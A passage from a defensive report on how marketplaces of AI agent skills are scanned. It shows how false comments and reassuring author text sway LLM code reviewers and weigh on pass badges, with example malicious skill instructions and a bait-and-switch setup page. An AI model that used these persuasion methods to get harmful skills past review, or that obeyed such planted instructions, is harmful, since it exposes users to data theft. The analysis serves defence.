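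| A tool's assurances, reworded as claims to verify | Detection rose 18 points in one test, but not significantly in the next | Almost none | Liu and Gao |
| A code change without its description | Reviewers rejected 16 of 32 bad changes they had approved | Loss of the author's reasons | Alexopoulos and colleagues |
| A code change without description, commit message or comments | Reviewers rejected 28 of the 32 | Loss of the author's reasons | Alexopoulos and colleagues |
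| A program without comments | Detection fell by up to 4 points in two models and rose by up to 4 in two others | Loss of useful comments | Thornton |
| The comments, plus an earlier verdict on the code alone | Comments hid no flaws from one detector, half from two and 96% from the fourth | A second call | Wu and Nita-Rotaru |
| Only comments that the code can confirm or refute | Fewer than 3% of false comments got past the filter | A second model call | Wu and Nita-Rotaru |
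| A tool's claims, plus the result of checking each one | Detection rose 12 points for one model and 6, not significantly, for another | Twice as many calls | Liu and Gao |
| The program, plus findings from conventional analysis tools | Detection averaged 96.9%, the best of four remedies | Running the tools | Thornton |

Wrongly rejecting harmless code is an important drawback, but most of these tests could not measure it because all the researchers except Liu and Gao tried their remedies only on bad code.

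### Instructions to be sceptical

Shahriar and colleagues tried two warnings in their simulated review, where reassuring text from the submitter had reversed many detections. In the milder warning, they told the model to ignore information about the change. In the stronger one, they listed where such information appears and said that the submitter might have written it.

The stronger warning removed about three quarters of the effect for GPT-5.2 and nearly nine tenths for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which went from losing 45% of its detections to losing 6%. The five open models still lost between 39% and 88% of theirs. Shahriar and colleagues conclude that warnings are insufficient, which is fair as a general rule, but an operator using either commercial model would gain a lot from adding a warning a few sentences long.

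Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse with either warning, and the researchers don't explain why. The full set of cues may already have made the model suspicious, and a model that obeys an instruction to ignore the text may also stop treating that text as evidence against the author. Nobody has tested this explanation.

Thornton also tried a sceptical prompt, which told five commercial models to treat all comments as untrusted. With the ordinary prompt, the models found 14 flaws in the bare programs that they missed when false comments were present. There were 4 such misses with the sceptical prompt and 10 with a third prompt, which prescribed a method for tracing data through the program. Many of the 14 misses were probably random, because the same models had also found 13 flaws only when the false comments were present. The sceptical prompt may therefore have helped less than the drop from 14 to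 4 suggests.

One of Liu and Gao's attempts shows how easily a new prompt can seem to work. They reworded each assurance as a claim to verify, so that "this is checked on line 12" was presented as merely something the tool had reported. With false assurances, deepseek-chat's detection rate rose from 64% to 82%, a highly significant gain. But they had chosen this wording because it did best of four on the same 83 functions. On 66 new functions, detection rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be due to chance. The false assurances had also done less damage on the new functions, so there was less for the new wording to undo.

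A marketplace could easily make the same mistake. If its staff try several warnings on a small set of known malicious skills and keep the best one, some of that warning's apparent success will be luck.

### Removing the text

Alexopoulos and colleagues had got 32 bad code changes past Claude Code or CodeRabbit, nearly all of them by adding persuasive text. When they removed only the description, the reviewers rejected 16 of the 32. Claude Code rejected 12 of its 17, but CodeRabbit rejected only 4 of its 15. Similar arguments remained in the code comments and in the commit message, a short note saved with each change.

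With all three kinds of text removed, only the four changes that had passed with a bare description still got through. Alexopoulos and colleagues then left in either the comments or the commit message. Claude Code did as well as it had with no text, but CodeRabbit approved one more bad change in each case, a different one each time. Removing only some of the text therefore leaves reviewers open to persuasion, because an author can put the argument in whatever text remains. In a skill's script, this could include file names, function names and the messages that the script prints.

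These results are good evidence that the text caused the approvals. They don't show that a reviewer works well without it, since the test contained no harmless changes. For example, if a programmer deletes a security check because another part of the program now performs it, a reviewer without the description may see only that the check is missing.

Thornton's results are weaker evidence for keeping comments than they seem, although they are often cited for it. Removing the false comments lowered DeepSeek Chat's detection rate from 93% to 89% and Perplexity Sonar Pro's from 92% to 91%. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's rate from 94.0% to 96.9% and GPT-5.2's from 91.9% to 95.9%. Thornton concludes that removal deprives weaker models of helpful context. However, removal only returned DeepSeek Chat to its detection rate on programs that never had comments, and its four-point advantage with comments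 could have been chance. Thornton also tested the remedies on several sets of false comments, but the comparison rates come from only one.

Another reason to keep comments is that earlier research found they help models detect vulnerabilities, which is why Wu and Nita-Rotaru rejected removing them all as a defence.

Liu and Gao found a similar drawback when they removed every assurance from their tool's notes and left the warnings. When the notes were true, this lowered the share of vulnerable functions that deepseek-chat found by 10 percentage points. When the assurances were false, removing them brought no improvement, probably because the false notes had replaced a true warning about the flaw and deleting them didn't restore it.

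### Separating the verdict from the comments

Wu and Nita-Rotaru provide the most direct comparison of instructions with changes to the review process. They used comments that a language model had written to answer each detector's own reasoning, and tested four defences:

- An instruction told the detector to treat every comment as untrusted and rely on the code.
- A longer instruction told it to reach a verdict from the code first, and to change that verdict only if it found a real mistake in its reasoning.
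- A separate call gave the detector the code without comments. The detector then received this first analysis together with the commented code.
- A second language model removed every comment that it could not verify from the code, before the detector saw anything.

Two of the detectors, OpenVul and VulnLLM-R, are small models trained to find vulnerabilities. Vul-RAG uses GPT-4o-mini to compare code with known vulnerabilities, and VulTrial has several GPT-4o agents debate the verdict. This is the share of each detector's correct detections that the comments reversed:

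| Defence | OpenVul | VulnLLM-R | Vul-RAG | VulTrial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 91.2% | 95.5% | 100% |
| Instruction to distrust comments | 93.9% | 93.8% | 42.3% | 99.0% |
| Instruction to judge the code first | 91.3% | 92.9% | 48.6% | 100% |
| First verdict from a separate call | 49.6% | 0% | 49.5% | 96.2% |
| Filter for unverifiable comments (easier test) | 2.5% | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

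The instructions barely helped three of the detectors. Their written reasoning often mentioned that the comments were untrusted but still relied on them. OpenVul and VulTrial later repeated the false claim as fact, while VulnLLM-R discussed at length whether the comment was justified before accepting it. The exception was Vul-RAG, where the simple instruction more than halved the attacker's success and worked slightly better than the separate first verdict.

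A separate verdict helps only if later steps don't discard it. VulnLLM-R never changed a correct first verdict, so the comments hid no vulnerabilities. This also suggests that a true explanation would not have changed its verdict either. In VulTrial, the later agents are meant to challenge earlier findings, and the false comments gave them an argument for doing so. ClawHub's final reviewer can also overrule the scanners' findings.

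The filter has by far the best figures, but its test was easier. For the other three defences, the attacker could revise the comments up to five times in response to the defended detector. The filter was tested only on comments that had worked, or come closest to working, against an undefended detector. An attacker who knew about the filter could revise the comments to get past it, and since the filter is a language model that reads the author's words, those words might sway it too.

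The comments also suited the filter, because Wu and Nita-Rotaru's attacker deliberately made claims that nobody could check from the code, such as a guarantee enforced elsewhere in the program or a clean result from an outside tool. A filter that removes only such claims might leave in "Nothing is uploaded", which can be checked against the visible code, even when the script uploads every receipt.

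### Checking each claim

Liu and Gao's most successful remedy deals with claims of that kind. The first call gives the model the code and the list of claims, and asks whether the code confirms or contradicts each one. A second call shows the model the confirmed and contradicted claims in separate lists, and asks for a verdict on the code.

They developed this method on one set of functions, then ran it once, unchanged, on 300 new pairs. With false assurances, deepseek-chat's detection rate rose from 54% to 66% (p = 0.002). It found 23 vulnerable functions it had previously missed and lost 6 it had found. With true notes, its overall accuracy on vulnerable and fixed functions stayed the same, so the gain did not come from flagging everything.

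For qwen-plus, the rate rose from 78% to 84% (p = 0.13), and its detection rate with true notes fell by five points. Both changes could be chance, so the method clearly succeeded in only one of the two cases.

Telling the model about the contradicted claims helped more than hiding them. In the development tests, detection rose by 13 points when the model was told about these claims, compared with 6 when they were silently removed. In the final test, deepseek-chat found about 60% of the flaws when given true notes about the operations, and slightly more when given checked false assurances about the same operations. A likely reason is that exposing a false assurance shows the model which safeguard is missing.

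The same should be true of skills, perhaps more so. If the author writes in the receipt sorter's README that nothing is uploaded, but the script uploads receipts, the contradiction shows where the harm is and that the author made a false statement about it. A reviewer that never sees the README misses this evidence.

This approach takes about twice as many calls, although the checking call is short because it returns only a list of results. Liu and Gao also found that changing only the order of work did little. When the model judged the code before seeing the notes and then reconsidered, detection rose by only five points in cases with false assurances.

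Giving the reviewer something specific to verify was also the best remedy Thornton tested. The reviewing models received findings from conventional analysis tools and had to decide whether those findings were right. The models then found 27 of 57 flaws they had previously missed. But such tools could detect every flaw in this set of programs, so the findings were probably much better than they would be in ordinary use. The tools would also help little with a skill whose harmful part is a plain sentence in SKILL.md.

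An added check can also lose real findings. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (Evron, 2026) describes three tools that treat a wrongly formatted reply from the model as "no vulnerability".

### The agent reads the text too

All of these tests used ordinary code, but the agent carries out the instructions in SKILL.md. Most skills on ClawHub contain no other file, so a reviewer that couldn't see SKILL.md would have nothing to review. Most of the malicious skills that VirusTotal studied contained no malicious code, so the reviewer would miss the harm in those too.

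A marketplace could try to remove only the claims and leave the instructions. This is easy for the receipt sorter, where the line about uploads is separate from the numbered steps. But many sentences contain both a claim and an instruction. Suppose the file tells the agent to copy the receipts to the company's own backup server. The words "the company's own" are a claim that a reviewer can't verify, but removing them changes the instruction from a backup to an unexplained upload.

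The agent also reads the documentation's claim that an instruction is legitimate, which may make it more willing to obey. VirusTotal found malicious skills that presented the theft of access keys as standard practice. A reviewer that saw only the instruction in those skills would be judging the attack without the false justification that the agent reads.

Removing text makes more sense for a README or for comments in a script, which normally don't affect what the skill does. A reviewer could first judge `sort.py` without its comments, much as in Wu and Nita-Rotaru's third defence. That would help only with skills that contain scripts.

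### Honest skills that need an explanation

Some code looks malicious until its author explains it. Trail of Bits found an example in Anthropic's official skills for Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Each skill includes a script that runs the office program LibreOffice where security settings block one of the ways programs communicate. To get around the block, the script makes LibreOffice load extra code that replaces some of the system's normal functions. If this code isn't already on the computer, the script builds it from text stored in its own file.

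Trail of Bits finds it hard to imagine a skill doing anything more suspicious than what this script does. The script's description says it helps LibreOffice run in restricted environments, and Trail of Bits thinks it was most likely written for the one where Claude's website runs its agent. The LLM reviewer in Cisco's scanner accepted the description's explanation and rated the problem low severity. One of the scanner's fixed rules, which ignores explanations, rated it medium.

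The remedies that work best against false comments could easily go wrong here. If a marketplace removed the explanation, its reviewer would see a program tampering with system functions for no stated reason. A filter for unverifiable claims might also remove the explanation, because nothing in the folder shows what the agent's environment blocks. A separate check of the claim would probably be inconclusive. Trail of Bits did not run the scanner without the explanation, so how much the explanation lowered the rating is unknown.

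Even a true explanation doesn't make the code safe. The script uses a ready-made copy of the extra code if it finds one in the computer's temporary folder, so anyone who could put a different file there could get the skill to run it. The explanation is a good reason to think Anthropic means no harm, but it doesn't cover this weakness.

The same scanner also accepted the explanation in Trail of Bits' malicious setup skill, which fetched code libraries from a supposed company server. Both explanations describe an environment that the reviewer can't see. The two skills differ mostly in facts that aren't in the folder, namely who published them and who really controls the server.

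### How much can the rest of the project show?

A reviewer can learn more about a skill by looking at the project it comes from. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, argue that scanners raise many false alarms because they examine skills in isolation. They collected 238,180 different skills from GitHub and three marketplaces. ClawHub's own scanners had flagged 46.8% of its skills. Five scanners examined the same 27,111 skills from skills.sh and flagged 8,402 between them, but only 33 were flagged by all five.

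The researchers then sampled 3,000 skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own GPT-5.3 analysis had rated as dangerous. They paired each skill with the GitHub repository that contained it and were able to download 2,887 of these pairs. A language model compared each skill with its repository, using up to 200 lines of the SKILL.md and README files and up to 100 lines from each of three other files. Only 15 pairs, or 0.52%, remained suspicious.

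Most of the alarms were probably false, but 0.52% is not a reliable estimate of how many of these skills are malicious. A skill remained suspicious only if it matched its repository and the repository itself looked suspicious without being a security tool. The 15 remaining cases therefore exclude any harmful skill in an otherwise innocent project.

The manual check was also small. Two researchers looked at 18 of the repositories and judged all of them harmless, but this result would not be surprising even if 15% of the whole sample were malicious. They relied on each repository's documentation, code and apparent function. Liu, Chen and colleagues, who also ran the skills they suspected, confirmed that 3.7% of those were malicious. That is seven times the rate Holzbauer and colleagues report, although the two studies used different scanners and skills.

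An author could fabricate much of the context that cleared these skills. The researchers combined two scores, both apparently out of 100:

```
context score = 0.7 × codebase score + 0.3 × metadata score
```

The codebase score measures how well the skill fits the repository's documentation and code, all of which the author can write. The metadata score covers the project's size, age, activity and popularity. A combined score of 60 or more put a skill in the highest of three groups, which included 48% of the sample. A brand-new project with a perfect codebase score and nothing for metadata would get 70. Holzbauer and colleagues describe the score as a way to set priorities rather than a verdict, and acknowledge that a sophisticated attacker could build a harmless-looking repository.

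Skills also often matched their repositories only superficially. About 72% of the skills matched their repository's subject at least moderately, but only 38% matched its code that well, and about a third of the repositories supplied no code to compare. An attacker can easily arrange a matching subject, for example by publishing a malicious receipt sorter alongside a README and some harmless scripts about receipts.

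Age and popularity are harder to fake, but a marketplace that required a track record would exclude many honest authors. In the sample, 43% of the repositories had no stars (GitHub's equivalent of a "like") and 67% had never been copied by another user. Repositories with flagged skills were similar on such measures to a random selection of others.

An attacker can also take over someone else's track record. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 marketplace skills that pointed to seven abandoned repositories whose names a stranger could have registered. One of these skills had 2,032 recorded downloads, and anyone who took over its address could have replaced the skill behind the listing. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that attackers can also inflate download counts, and saw many malicious skills with high counts before their removal.

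Repository context costs about one cent per skill and probably helps reduce false alarms, because an honest author's project often explains an odd-looking skill better than the skill itself does. But most of this context is more of the author's own description, so it protects much less against an author who has prepared for the review.

### When the author sets the standard

Comparing a skill with its surroundings also requires choosing what to compare it with, and many reviews use the skill's stated purpose. OpenClaw's "coherence" test does so in part. The policy that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues used for the scan by the security company Snyk defines prompt injection as "Hidden/deceptive instructions outside of the stated purpose of the skill."

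Under a rule like this, the same instruction can be an attack in one skill and a feature in another. An instruction to send every receipt to an outside address doesn't fit a skill that "sorts a folder of receipts by month", but it does fit one that "sorts receipts and shares them with your accountant". A thief who owns that address can therefore make the instruction fit by editing one line of the description.

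The rule does help somewhat. An author who claims the broader purpose has to state it openly, and a user who reads the description may object to the sharing. The words "hidden" and "deceptive" also cover instructions the author tries to conceal, whatever the purpose. Many current attackers don't try to keep their story consistent. The policy's scanner flagged most of the confirmed malicious skills and none of the 100 most popular skills on skills.sh. But the researchers had found those malicious skills by reading what their scanners flagged, so a high detection rate was almost guaranteed.

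Snyk's other policies depend less on what the author says. They cover downloads from unknown sources, careless handling of passwords, access to bank accounts or trading platforms, and changes to system services. A skill that can move money gets a warning even if the author openly describes it as a trading tool, since Snyk considers such access risky but not malicious in itself. If the scanner applies the policy as written, an author can't remove this warning by rewriting the description.

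The drawback of these warnings is that they also apply to many honest skills. Individual policies of this less severe kind raised warnings on up to 9% of the popular skills.sh skills and up to 18% of all skills on ClawHub. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reviewed the warnings by hand and considered those on harmless skills justified, because they pointed to real risks. But a user warned that a skill can read passwords still doesn't know whether its author intends to steal them, and to judge that, the user has to return to the author's account of what the skill is for.

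OpenClaw tries to avoid this circularity by judging a skill against what a user would reasonably expect. That is a better standard than the author's word alone, because users have their own expectations about what a calculator or a receipt sorter should do. It still isn't enough to catch the setup skill from Trail of Bits, because a user would expect a skill that sets up a company's computers to connect them to the company's library server. The skill's description, instructions and script are all consistent with this, and the only problem is that the server could belong to an attacker.

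## What does a pass badge certify?

A pass badge certifies that particular scanners, reading one version of a skill, found nothing they rated serious enough to act on. OpenClaw, Vercel, Cisco and Anthropic all warn that a good result doesn't guarantee safety. Their thresholds differ widely. The result alone also doesn't show how much it depended on the author's explanations.

### Who gets the check, and what stops a skill

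OpenClaw runs ClawHub, and the cloud company Vercel runs skills.sh. Cisco's scanner is a program that anyone can run. Anthropic has one check for skills and plugins that people upload inside customer companies and another for its public plugin directory. A plugin is a bundle that can contain several skills and other tools.

These were the rules in late 2026, according to OpenClaw, Vercel's *API Reference*, Cisco's *Skill Scanner* and Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning*:

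| Check | What the best result means | What stops a skill | What only brings a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | No visible issue above low risk | A "malicious" verdict or a moderation hold | "Review" or "warn" |
| skills.sh | One partner company considers it safe | Failing every partner's audit | Failing some of the audits |
| Cisco's scanner | No finding of high or critical severity | Whatever severity the user chooses | Anything milder |
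| Anthropic, company uploads | No sign of malicious behaviour | "Fail", or an unfinished scan | "Warn" |
| Anthropic, public directory | The version passed every automated check | A failed check or a reviewer's refusal | Nothing, as doubtful versions wait for a reviewer |

Most of ClawHub's scanners can't block a skill by themselves. OpenClaw says that A.I.G does not block installation, and according to an earlier version of ClawHub's audit page, neither did the fixed rules. Koc and colleagues describe SkillSpector's findings as advisory. Blocking therefore depends mostly on the final LLM reviewer, which has read the author's account of the skill.

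ClawHub's definition refers to "visible" findings, and the public audit leaves out findings in which the reviewer has low confidence. An author might therefore only need to make the reviewer unsure of a finding, or get it to rate the finding as low, rather than convince it that the skill is harmless.

A skill on skills.sh isn't audited until somebody installs it, and the results can take a few minutes, so the first user installs it without seeing an audit. Up to five partners (Gen, Socket, Snyk, Runlayer and ZeroLeaks) then publish separate results. Vercel's *About skills.sh* says the site removes skills that fail every partner's audit, so one lenient partner can keep a harmful skill in the directory. According to Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh*, the site hides skills flagged as malicious from the rankings and search results, but people can still reach them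 by a direct link, with a warning. Vercel doesn't say how many partners have to flag a skill before the site hides it.

Some passes openly depend on the author's text. In March, Gen Agent Trust Hub's *skill-security-auditor* (2026) passed a skill that scans other skills, partly because "its behavior is consistent with its documentation." The day before, Gen Agent Trust Hub's *agentaudit-skill* (2026) had rated another security skill safe while flagging it for remote code execution, prompt injection and data exfiltration. The audit noted that the installation command runs a script from the author's official repository, and that the skill's orders to the agent serve to enforce security checks. Both verdicts may well be right, but a user who sees only "Pass" wouldn't know that the second skill downloads and runs code.

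Vercel has also run its own review, described in February in *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard*. Claude considered whether a user could read a skill and understand what it would do. It flagged, for instance, disguised code and commands that download and run a program "with no explanation of what it does". This is a reasonable test for hidden behaviour, but it encourages authors to supply an explanation, and a false one could satisfy it. A malicious skill can also be easy to read, as the setup skill from Trail of Bits was.

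That setup skill also met Cisco's definition of "safe", because none of the scanner's findings was high or critical. Cisco states that the tool "does not certify security" and that a scan without findings doesn't mean there is no risk. But the sample output in Cisco's *Quick Start* shows "SAFE" for a skill with no findings.

A pass from Cisco's scanner means little unless the reader knows which settings were used. The LLM reviewer is optional and requires a paid or private access key, so a skill can pass without any LLM review. Users can also choose a strict, balanced or permissive policy.

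### Does Anthropic scan only for Enterprise customers?

Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic checks add-ons for malware only on its Enterprise plan, which has a minimum of 20 seats. Anthropic's support page confirms this for skills and plugins that a company's own people upload. If an employee of a ten-person company on the cheaper Team plan uploads a skill from ClawHub, Anthropic doesn't scan it.

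The report is too broad, though, because Anthropic also scans every plugin version that developers submit to its public directory before people can install it. By default, a human reviewer then publishes each version that passes, although Anthropic can allow later versions to go live automatically. The depth of the check also varies. In the directory's FAQ, Anthropic calls it a "basic automated review" and says that plugins with an "Anthropic Verified" badge have had additional review for quality and safety.

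Enterprise customers don't get complete coverage either. The scan skips skills that a company already had when it turned scanning on and skills that people create with Claude. It doesn't run for organisations with certain privacy arrangements, such as zero data retention. Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* adds that skills uploaded through the API aren't scanned.

An owner can also allow a skill that failed, which removes the warning banner for everyone in the company who has access to that version. A colleague who sees no warning therefore can't assume that the skill passed, because it may have failed or never been scanned.

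### Scanners that answer different questions

How much a second or third pass adds to the first depends on what each scanner looks for. Koc and colleagues compared VirusTotal, SkillSpector and ClawHub's fixed rules on the 67,453 skills in their May snapshot. At least one of the three flagged 35,600 skills. In 81.9% of those cases only one scanner flagged the skill, and all three flagged just 468 skills.

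The paper also compares the flags with the LLM reviewer's final verdicts:

| Final verdict | Skills | VirusTotal flagged | Fixed rules flagged | SkillSpector flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% |

SkillSpector flagged 14 of the 206 malicious skills (6.8%), and the other 192 have no SkillSpector result. The low rate therefore reflects missing results, not a failure to recognise malicious skills. About 98% of all skills in the snapshot have a SkillSpector result, and the paper doesn't explain why most of the malicious ones lack one.

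Koc and colleagues interpret the contrast between 6.8% and 72.8% as a sign that the tools specialise, with VirusTotal detecting malware in bundled files and SkillSpector detecting risky instructions and permissions. They are probably right, but the missing results make this contrast poor evidence. The suspicious skills are better evidence, because SkillSpector flagged three quarters of them and VirusTotal only an eighth.

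The overlap is low partly because SkillSpector flagged far more skills (32,856) than VirusTotal (5,225). Even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that VirusTotal did, they would have agreed on only 16% of the skills that either one flagged. They actually agreed on 9.4%. SkillSpector flagged 63% of the skills that VirusTotal flagged, compared with 49% of all skills, so their flags are only weakly related.

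If the thief's receipt sorter steals receipts through a plain sentence in SKILL.md, antivirus engines have no harmful file to recognise, so a good VirusTotal result is no evidence against the theft. SkillSpector gave a risk score of 100 to a skill that copies a user's meeting notes through the user's existing login, while the LLM reviewer called the same skill clean. Koc and colleagues consider both results correct, because the score describes the access the user grants and the verdict concerns wrongdoing.

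A skill can be classed as "malicious" without attacking the person who installs it. One of the 206 is a browser tool that openly helps users get past websites' bot detection. ClawHub's reviewer rejected it because of what its users might do to others.

### When a persuaded reviewer supplies the labels

The verdicts in the dataset are automated, and nearly all came from GPT-5.5. If an author persuades the model that a harmful skill is safe, the dataset records the skill as clean.

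Suppose a developer then tests a new scanner against these labels, and it correctly flags a skill that was labeled safe because of its author's explanation. The developer would count the warning as a false alarm, and might adjust the scanner until it passed such skills too. A model trained on the labels could learn the same mistake directly. Koc and colleagues encourage others to build models from the data, and OpenClaw's ClawScan program can use part of it as a benchmark.

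The paper warns users not to treat the labels as ground truth and suggests having people label a sample of the skills, with extra weight on difficult cases such as those where the scanners disagree. This would help, but it could easily miss a skill whose explanation got it past both the scanners and the final reviewer, since the scanners would not have disagreed about it.

It is hard to tell how often this has already happened. SkillSpector flagged 2,192 skills for possible data exfiltration, meaning they might send data off the user's computer, and the LLM reviewer classified 1,196 of those as clean. Most of the 1,196 are presumably harmless, like Koc and colleagues' example of an email summariser that delivers to a channel the user has set up. But the released data includes no human labels to show which ones are.

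### What a pass leaves open

A scanner can judge only what it reads. Saha and colleagues built a copy of ClawHub's review, and harmful instructions beyond its reading limit always got through. According to Cisco's documentation, its LLM reviewer covers SKILL.md and scripts, while its analysis of how data moves through a program covers only Python. A harmful instruction in another document, such as a guide that SKILL.md refers the agent to, might therefore be checked only against fixed patterns.

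A pass also applies to only one version. Anthropic scans each new version, and its community marketplace ties each plugin to one exact state of its code, so an author can't quietly replace the files. Skills on skills.sh stay in their authors' repositories. In the review process Vercel described in February, installing a skill triggered a comparison with the last reviewed version, and any change led to a new review. The first person to install a changed skill could therefore have received it before that review finished.

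The material that a skill's files point to can change even if the files don't. In June 2026, The Hacker News reported a test by the security firm AIR, which had published a skill advertised as a way to build web pages with Stitch, a Google design tool. The skill sent the agent to a web address for setup instructions. AIR owned the address, which at first led to the genuine Stitch documentation. Every scanner that AIR tried marked the skill safe, including Cisco's, NVIDIA's and the ones on skills.sh. AIR later replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script, which only sent the user's email address to the firm.

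AIR had also given the skill some credibility by getting it into a collection with about 36,000 GitHub stars, and then advertised it on Instagram. AIR says the skill reached roughly 26,000 agents, but this figure is unconfirmed, and the firm was about to launch a skill marketplace that would benefit from the publicity.

The scanners in AIR's test may have classified the submitted files correctly, since the harmful instructions weren't in them. They could still have warned that the skill depended on a page its owner could rewrite. Checking who owned the address might also have helped, because it didn't belong to Google. Anthropic's checklist for companies includes a similar step.

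Finally, a harmless skill may not do what it promises, which is most serious when it promises security. Snyk's *Why Your “Skill Scanner” Is Just False Security (and Maybe Malware)* (2026) describes a test of Skill Defender, a ClawHub skill that checks other skills and had a "benign" badge from VirusTotal. Skill Defender reported no findings in a fake deployment tool that Snyk had written to secretly send the computer's name to a remote server. It then reported 20 findings in its own folder and rated itself dangerous, because its files contain the patterns it searches for.

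The "benign" badge may have been accurate, since nothing in Snyk's account suggests that Skill Defender is malware, but it didn't cover whether the tool works. Snyk tested Skill Defender on only one harmful skill, so the result doesn't show how often it misses threats. Snyk also promotes its own scanner in the same article. Anthropic acknowledges that its scan has a similar limit and won't catch a skill that behaves in unintended ways without being malicious. For example, a receipt sorter that adds up the totals wrongly could pass every check described here.

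### How many badged skills are malicious?

Suppose that authors submit 1,000 skills to a marketplace and 5% of them are malicious. The reviewer catches 80% of the malicious skills and passes 90% of the harmless ones:

```
malicious skills that pass:   50 × (1 - 0.80)  =  10
harmless skills that pass:   950 × 0.90        = 855

malicious share of passes:   10 / (10 + 855)   = about 1.2%
```

The badge is useful in this example because a skill with the badge is much less likely to be malicious than the average submission. If reassuring documentation lowers the detection rate from 80% to 60%, twenty malicious skills pass instead of ten, and their share of all passes rises to 20 out of 875, or about 2.3%.

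This 20-point drop in detection nearly doubles the risk that a passed skill is malicious, because the reviewer misses twice as many malicious skills. The same drop increases the risk proportionally more when the reviewer is better to begin with. If detection falls from 95% to 75%, the malicious share of passes grows almost fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.4%.

Reassurance might also make the reviewer more lenient towards harmless skills, as it did in several of the experiments on ordinary code. More harmless skills would then pass, but this would only slightly reduce the share of passes that are malicious. Even if every harmless skill passed, that share would be 2.1%.

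These rates are illustrative. The starting figure of 5% is higher than the confirmed rate of 1.9% on ClawHub. At 1.9%, the malicious share of passes would still roughly double, from about 0.4% to 0.9%.

A user's risk also grows with the number of skills installed. A user who picks ten badged skills at random would have an 11% chance of getting at least one malicious one in the original example, and a 21% chance if detection falls to 60%. Real users don't pick at random, and an attacker who buys advertisements, as AIR did, can reach far more people than you would expect from the number of malicious skills.

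### Authors who try again

The calculation assumes that everyone submits once. But the author of a blocked malicious skill can change the text and try again, while an honest author whose skill has passed has no reason to. This is how the malicious share of passes would grow if every attempt had the same independent chance and only malicious authors retried:

| Attempts allowed | Reviewer catches 80% each time | Reviewer catches 60% each time |
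|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 4.4% |
| 5 | 3.8% | 5.1% |

If the reviewer detects a malicious skill 60% of the time and each attempt is independent, the skill has about a 92% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Since 5% of submitted skills were malicious, about 4.6% of skills with a badge would be malicious even if every harmless skill passed. The badge is therefore little evidence that a skill is safe.

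The table is too pessimistic in two ways. It leaves out retries by honest authors after a false alarm, which would lower the last figure to about 4.6%. It also treats attempts as independent, but tests by Alexopoulos and colleagues showed that they are not. However, the table also leaves out feedback, which made retries far more successful in the same tests.

Marketplaces have good reason to give feedback, because an author whose harmless skill fails needs to know what to fix. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* tells authors whose versions are blocked to download the scan results, correct the listing and upload it under a new version number. OpenClaw also checks publishers for signs of abuse every day and can ban them. Authors who test openly on the marketplace risk a ban, but they can avoid this by first running the published ClawScan program on their own computers.

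Anthropic's rules limit retries more. When someone uploads the same skill to a company twice, the scan returns the stored result, so an author can't keep submitting identical text until it passes. In the public directory, a plugin that fails its first security scan isn't scanned again until the author resubmits it. If an update to a published plugin fails the scan, later versions have to wait for a human reviewer. Each organisation can make at most ten new submissions a day, though this limit doesn't appear to cover new versions of an existing submission.

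When a skill fails a scan, Anthropic still shows the developer the type of problem if the scan recorded one, for example "Sends data to an undisclosed destination". The developer can fix this by disclosing the destination, but a dishonest one might give a false explanation of who receives the data.

If the receipt sorter passed ClawHub's review, an accurate badge might read: "On 1 December 2026, automated scanners and a language model read version 1.0 of this skill, including its author's claims, and reported no visible issue above low risk. They did not run the skill. This result does not cover later versions or anything the skill loads from elsewhere."

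## How should a review treat the author's claims?

A review should establish what a skill does before it considers the author's explanation, and then check that explanation claim by claim. That gives six steps:

1. Record what the skill does from its code and instructions, before reading any explanation.
2. List the author's claims separately, each with the passage it comes from.
3. Compare the two lists.
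4. Let a claim lower a finding only if the code, a test or an outside source confirms it.
5. Keep some rule-based findings that no model verdict can cancel.
6. Enforce the declared limits when the skill runs.

None of the systems described here includes all six steps, but researchers have tested parts of most steps. The fullest example comes from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42's *Trust No Skill* summarises the method, and *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) gives the details and the latest figures.

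For example, an invented skill called note-formatter tidies the headings and lists in a folder of notes. Its README says it works only on the user's computer, but its script sends the text of each note to an outside web address.

### Record the behaviour first

Wu and colleagues describe every skill with the same 29 capabilities, which fall into seven families:

| Family | Capabilities | Examples |
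|---|---|---|
| Network | 4 | Sending web requests, downloading and running a program |
| Files | 7 | Reading sensitive files, deleting files |
| Running programs | 4 | Starting another program |
| Environment | 3 | Reading stored settings, which may include passwords |
| Encoding | 3 | Encrypting or compressing data |
| Credentials | 3 | Reading or transmitting passwords and keys |
| Instructions to the agent | 5 | Overriding other instructions, concealing actions |

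Using one fixed list for both behaviour and claims makes the two easy to compare, but the reviewer will miss any behaviour that isn't on the list.

Ordinary programs find these capabilities in a skill's code, so the author's reassurances don't affect what they find. For Python, they trace data from its source, such as a file, to its destination, such as a web request. For JavaScript and shell scripts, they only match patterns within a single file, so they miss data that passes between files.

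Instructions are harder to handle because a language model has to read SKILL.md and the README to work out what the agent would do, which exposes it to the author's explanations from the first step. Most ClawHub skills contain no code, and for those a model produces the entire record of behaviour.

The record also contains many errors. Two models that had taken no part in the extraction checked 167 capabilities from 69 skills. One agreed with 74% of them and the other with 49%. Wu and colleagues estimate from such checks that the extraction missed about a third of the capabilities. Results were more positive when two people, one of them an author of the paper, checked 150 mismatches between claims and behaviour. Both reached a firm answer on 122, and the evidence supported between 88% and 98% of those.

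The evidence for recording behaviour before reading the author's explanation is mixed. Reaching a first verdict from the code alone fully protected one of Wu and Nita-Rotaru's detectors but hardly helped another, in which a later step revisited the question. Liu and Gao gained little by changing the order. Recording the behaviour first probably helps only if later steps can't erase the record. Wu and colleagues extract claims and behaviour in parallel, so their results don't show whether order matters.

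### List the claims separately

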